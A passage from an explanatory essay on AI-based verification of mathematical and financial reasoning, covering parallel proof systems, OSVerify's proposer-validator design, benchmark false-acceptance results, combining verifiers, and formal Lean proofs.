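Rethlas ran three times on another problem, about matroids, and its verifier rejected every draft. Liu gives several reasons a single loop can get stuck. The loop follows one idea at a time, and the proof is a single document that two generators can't safely edit at once. The generator also rereads the whole draft in every round, including finished proofs of lemmas when it needs only their statements.

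Danus runs parallel workers that share a graph of facts its verifier has accepted. It solved the matroid problem in about five days with seven generators. The graph grew to 3,157 facts, and the final proof used 499 of them. This structure makes false acceptances more dangerous. If 1% of the accepted facts were wrong, independently of one another, the chance that all 499 were right would be only 0.7%. At 0.1%, it would be 61%. Danus can delete a false fact and everything that depends on it, but only after the mistake is found. Liu reports that the verifier occasionally accepted false facts, and cites this as a reason to spend more computing on verification.

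### How OSVerify divides the work

OSVerify, which provided the stricter verifier in the last row of the table above, applies generate-then-verify to verification itself. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe that a specific claim of error is easier to judge than a whole solution. So they have one agent, the proposer, search for errors and another, the validator, judge each suspected error.

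1. A model splits the solution into two parts and each part into two again, unless a part is already too simple to divide. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces, counting the whole solution.
2. For each piece, the proposer reads the question, the full solution and the piece, and lists possible errors with an explanation of why each would matter.
3. The validator reads the question, the full solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial.
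4. The validator repeats each judgement 16 times. The solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes for any one error.
5. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

For the loan, the proposer might flag the line "interest = £12,000 × 6% × 3" for ignoring the monthly repayments. The validator would then need to check only that line and its effect on the answer. False alarms from the proposer matter less than missed errors, because the validator should dismiss false alarms but can't catch an error that the proposer never flags.

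A test on research-level proofs supports the division. Nie and colleagues measured how well one model's scores separated good items from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.68 when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. The labels for the proposed errors came from a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, so the 0.90 partly measures agreement between two models.

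### What OSVerify caught

Nie and colleagues wanted to save mathematicians from reading bad proofs without losing the rare good ones, so they allowed each verifier to reject at most 5% of valid solutions and measured what share of invalid ones it caught. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, OSVerify caught 70.4% of invalid solutions. A vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution caught 38.4%, and a single judgement caught none. The table gives these results as false acceptance rates.

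| Verifier | Putnam | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

The two figures of 100% arise because a single judge rejected more than 5% of valid solutions and had no threshold to adjust, so it could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. They do not mean that the judge missed every error.

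Hard2Verify contains 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, with expert labels for every step. FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to the 20 research questions that mathematicians have released in the two rounds of First Proof. In all three tests, the verifier had no access to reference answers or formal proof checkers.

These results came from gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model by late 2026. Nie and colleagues chose it to imitate a situation in which the problems are too hard for the verifier to solve reliably. With GPT-5 mini instead, OSVerify's false acceptance rates were 17.1%, 14.3% and 40.0%. The results are good evidence that a verifier can find faults in a solution without being able to solve the problem. They also show that research proofs are much harder to check, since even the trained validator accepted more than a third of the invalid ones.

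Nie and colleagues trained the validator by rewarding it for correct verdicts on 1,687 proposed errors. For invalid solutions, an untrained validator with access to the reference answer chose which errors counted as substantial. Training helped most on the Putnam problems, where it cut false acceptances by almost two-thirds. But the valid solutions in that test are official ones and models wrote all the invalid ones, so a verifier could gain by recognising the style of an official solution. The training data also included other Putnam problems. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the valid and the invalid solutions, training brought no improvement. Nie and colleagues explain this differently, saying that the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the errors the proposer found there.

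The tests are also small. The Putnam set has 50 valid solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows two, and the other sets allow only one. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure the results, which an operator can't do. For the Putnam problems, they repeated the test with thresholds set on 100 other valid solutions.

| Target for false rejections | Verifier | False rejections | False acceptances |
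|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Vote among 16 | 0 of 50 | 58 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 13 of 58 |
| 10% | Vote among 16 | 1 of 50 | 41 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 11 of 58 |

OSVerify kept its advantage in this more realistic test. Voting did badly at the 5% target because the safe threshold was above the maximum of 16 votes, so it could never reject anything.

The choice of verifier greatly affects an expert's workload. Suppose one candidate solution in twenty is valid, and each verifier rejects 5% of valid solutions. At the Putnam rates, the expert would read about 13 solutions for each valid one after voting, 7 after OSVerify and 3 after OSVerify with the trained validator. Even in the best case, two out of three solutions that pass are wrong. That is acceptable if an expert reads every one, but not if the system sends them straight to customers. A bank would instead fix the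 highest false acceptance rate it could tolerate and then see how many good responses it had to reject.

OSVerify also uses a lot of computation. On Hard2Verify it used about 187,000 tokens per solution, roughly half of them for the validator's repeated votes, though it still beat voting when both were allowed the same number of tokens. Liu estimates that checking a research paper or proof takes one to five hours. A loan customer could not wait that long, but a mathematician might otherwise spend weeks on the same task.

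### Errors that stronger reviewers missed

With more powerful models, OSVerify has found mistakes in recent research that other AI reviewers missed. Liu, who is also one of its developers, describes three cases.

- OpenAI released eleven preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem in its field. OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a significant mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived correction.
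- GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture about two ways of describing the same algebraic objects, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After a repair, three more AI reviews found nothing, and OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.
- Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture. OSVerify found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

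In the Manin case, the most informative one, reviewer models from two companies missed the same error, so using a different model family does not guarantee independent judgement. OSVerify found the error with an older OpenAI model than the one used as a reviewer, which suggests that the search method mattered more than the model's general ability.

These cases include only successes. A verifier that raised fifty objections to every long paper would probably also find a real mistake in each, but an expert would need a lot of time to check the objections. Nie and colleagues note that earlier AI checkers found genuine errors in published papers, but that many of their objections were wrong. The benchmark results better show how often OSVerify raises false alarms, though only for weaker models.

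### Combining verifiers

The simplest way to compensate for an unreliable verifier is to ask the same model many times, but extra votes soon stop helping. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of votes on Putnam solutions from 16 to 64, the false acceptance rate rose from 58.6% to 60.3%. On FirstProof-Eval it stayed at 64.4%. Repetition removes random errors, but the errors that remained were consistent across votes. Iyengar's experiment with nine verdicts on MATH-500 had a similar result.

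Changing the voting rule does not solve this. When one vote out of 16 was enough to reject a solution, gpt-oss-120b rejected more than 10% of valid Putnam solutions. When rejection required all 16 votes, it accepted 80% of invalid ones.

Combining different kinds of check works better than using one alone. Nie and colleagues added OSVerify's validator to two existing verifiers, to check the errors those verifiers flagged. One verifier has several instances of a model debate the solution. The other, pseudo-formalization, rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each one. The table gives false acceptance rates on Hard2Verify when the false rejection rate is at most 5%.

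| Source of the proposed errors | Voting | With OSVerify's validator |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between models | 21.2% | 15.4% |
| Checking proof blocks | 10.4% | 5.6% |

The last figure is about a third of the rate for OSVerify alone on the same test. When no false rejections were allowed, voting on proof blocks had to accept everything, while adding the validator reduced the false acceptance rate to 7.4%. BiVerify's two directions of checking fit the same pattern. An operator with a fixed budget should therefore prefer two different methods of checking to many repetitions of one.

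### Formal proof checkers and program tests

Some verifiers do not depend on a model's judgement. A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Once a proof passes, as Ju and colleagues explain, a reader only has to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended claim. The proof can be any length. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, reportedly runs to about 17 million lines, which nobody could check by hand.

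Ju and colleagues combined the two approaches. Rethlas wrote an ordinary proof that settled a question the mathematician D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014, and the proof passed Rethlas's verifier. A second system, Archon, then translated the proof into Lean, filling gaps that the original and its references had left open.

The weak point is now translating statements into a formal language. *Turing Agent* describes a system that translates statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Lean accepted nearly all of its translations of 143 statements as well formed, but only about 57% to 62% had the same meaning as the original. A translation can mistakenly change an assumption or cover fewer cases. For example, a translated statement about loan repayments that accidentally assumed an interest rate of zero might be easy to prove, but it would not apply to a loan at 6%.

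The same issue has already caused a dispute over a major result. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the equations of fluid flow with an outside force, along with about 230,000 lines of Lean. According to Liu, critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the ordinary mathematical one. Lean cannot check this, because it has no access to what the mathematicians meant.

In Turing Agent, a model still has to compare the two statements. The system reviews its translation of the main theorem before starting the proof, then keeps that translation fixed. It also reviews intermediate claims when their meaning is in doubt. The model has to judge only a statement and its definitions, instead of a proof that may be thousands of times longer.

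Program tests shift the burden of checking much as Lean proofs do, but a test covers only the inputs its author chose, while a proof covers every case in the statement. This is why wrong programs passed their tests in Iyengar's data.

The bank's repayment program has the same limit. It calculates correctly from the terms it receives, but something has to extract those terms from the customer's question. If a model interprets "6%" as an effective annual rate, which already includes the effect of monthly compounding, the program returns £364.20 and rejects the correct £365.06. A person or a second model can check that interpretation much more easily than a page of financial reasoning. When a task has a reliable formal version, the second model is therefore best used to check the translation into that version.

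### What would settle the dispute

Most of the evidence so far on whether a second model can judge complex reasoning comes from mathematics, where experts can eventually agree on which judgment was right. Even there, a few more experiments would make the answer much clearer.

One experiment would directly test for shared errors. Researchers would collect wrong answers from one current model and have three verifiers judge them: the same model in the same conversation, the same model with a fresh context, and a model from another family. All three would use the same number of tokens and have the same limit on false rejections. If the fresh instance did as well as the model from another family, the main problem would be the influence of the generator's own reasoning, which Rethlas already removes. If only the model from another family did better, operators would need to buy verifiers from a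 different supplier. If all three passed the same wrong answers, operators would need a different method of checking, or a program.

Another test would show whether verifiers improve as fast as generators. Iyengar found that stronger generators make mistakes that program tests are more likely to miss, and OSVerify's published error rates come from weak models. Researchers could repeat Nie and colleagues' experiment each year with the best available generator and verifier, using thresholds fixed in advance. A steady or falling false acceptance rate would support using a second model, while a rising rate would mean that better generators were making the verifier less useful as people came to rely on it more.

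Formal proofs could supply proofs known to be valid for such tests. If Lean has accepted a proof and experts agree that its formal statement matches the intended theorem, a verifier that reports a fatal error in a faithful written version is raising a false alarm. Invalid proofs should come from models' own failed attempts, since errors that researchers plant in good work are easier to find and repair.

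An operator can't run this kind of experiment on tasks without a checkable answer, but it can still measure how often the verifier agrees with people. The bank could give several experienced advisers a random sample of released and rejected responses to judge, without revealing the verifier's decisions. If the advisers agreed with one another much more often than with the verifier, the verifier would not be ready to judge recommendations alone. If they disagreed with one another as often as with the verifier, the bank would have to write a clearer rule before any verifier could enforce it.
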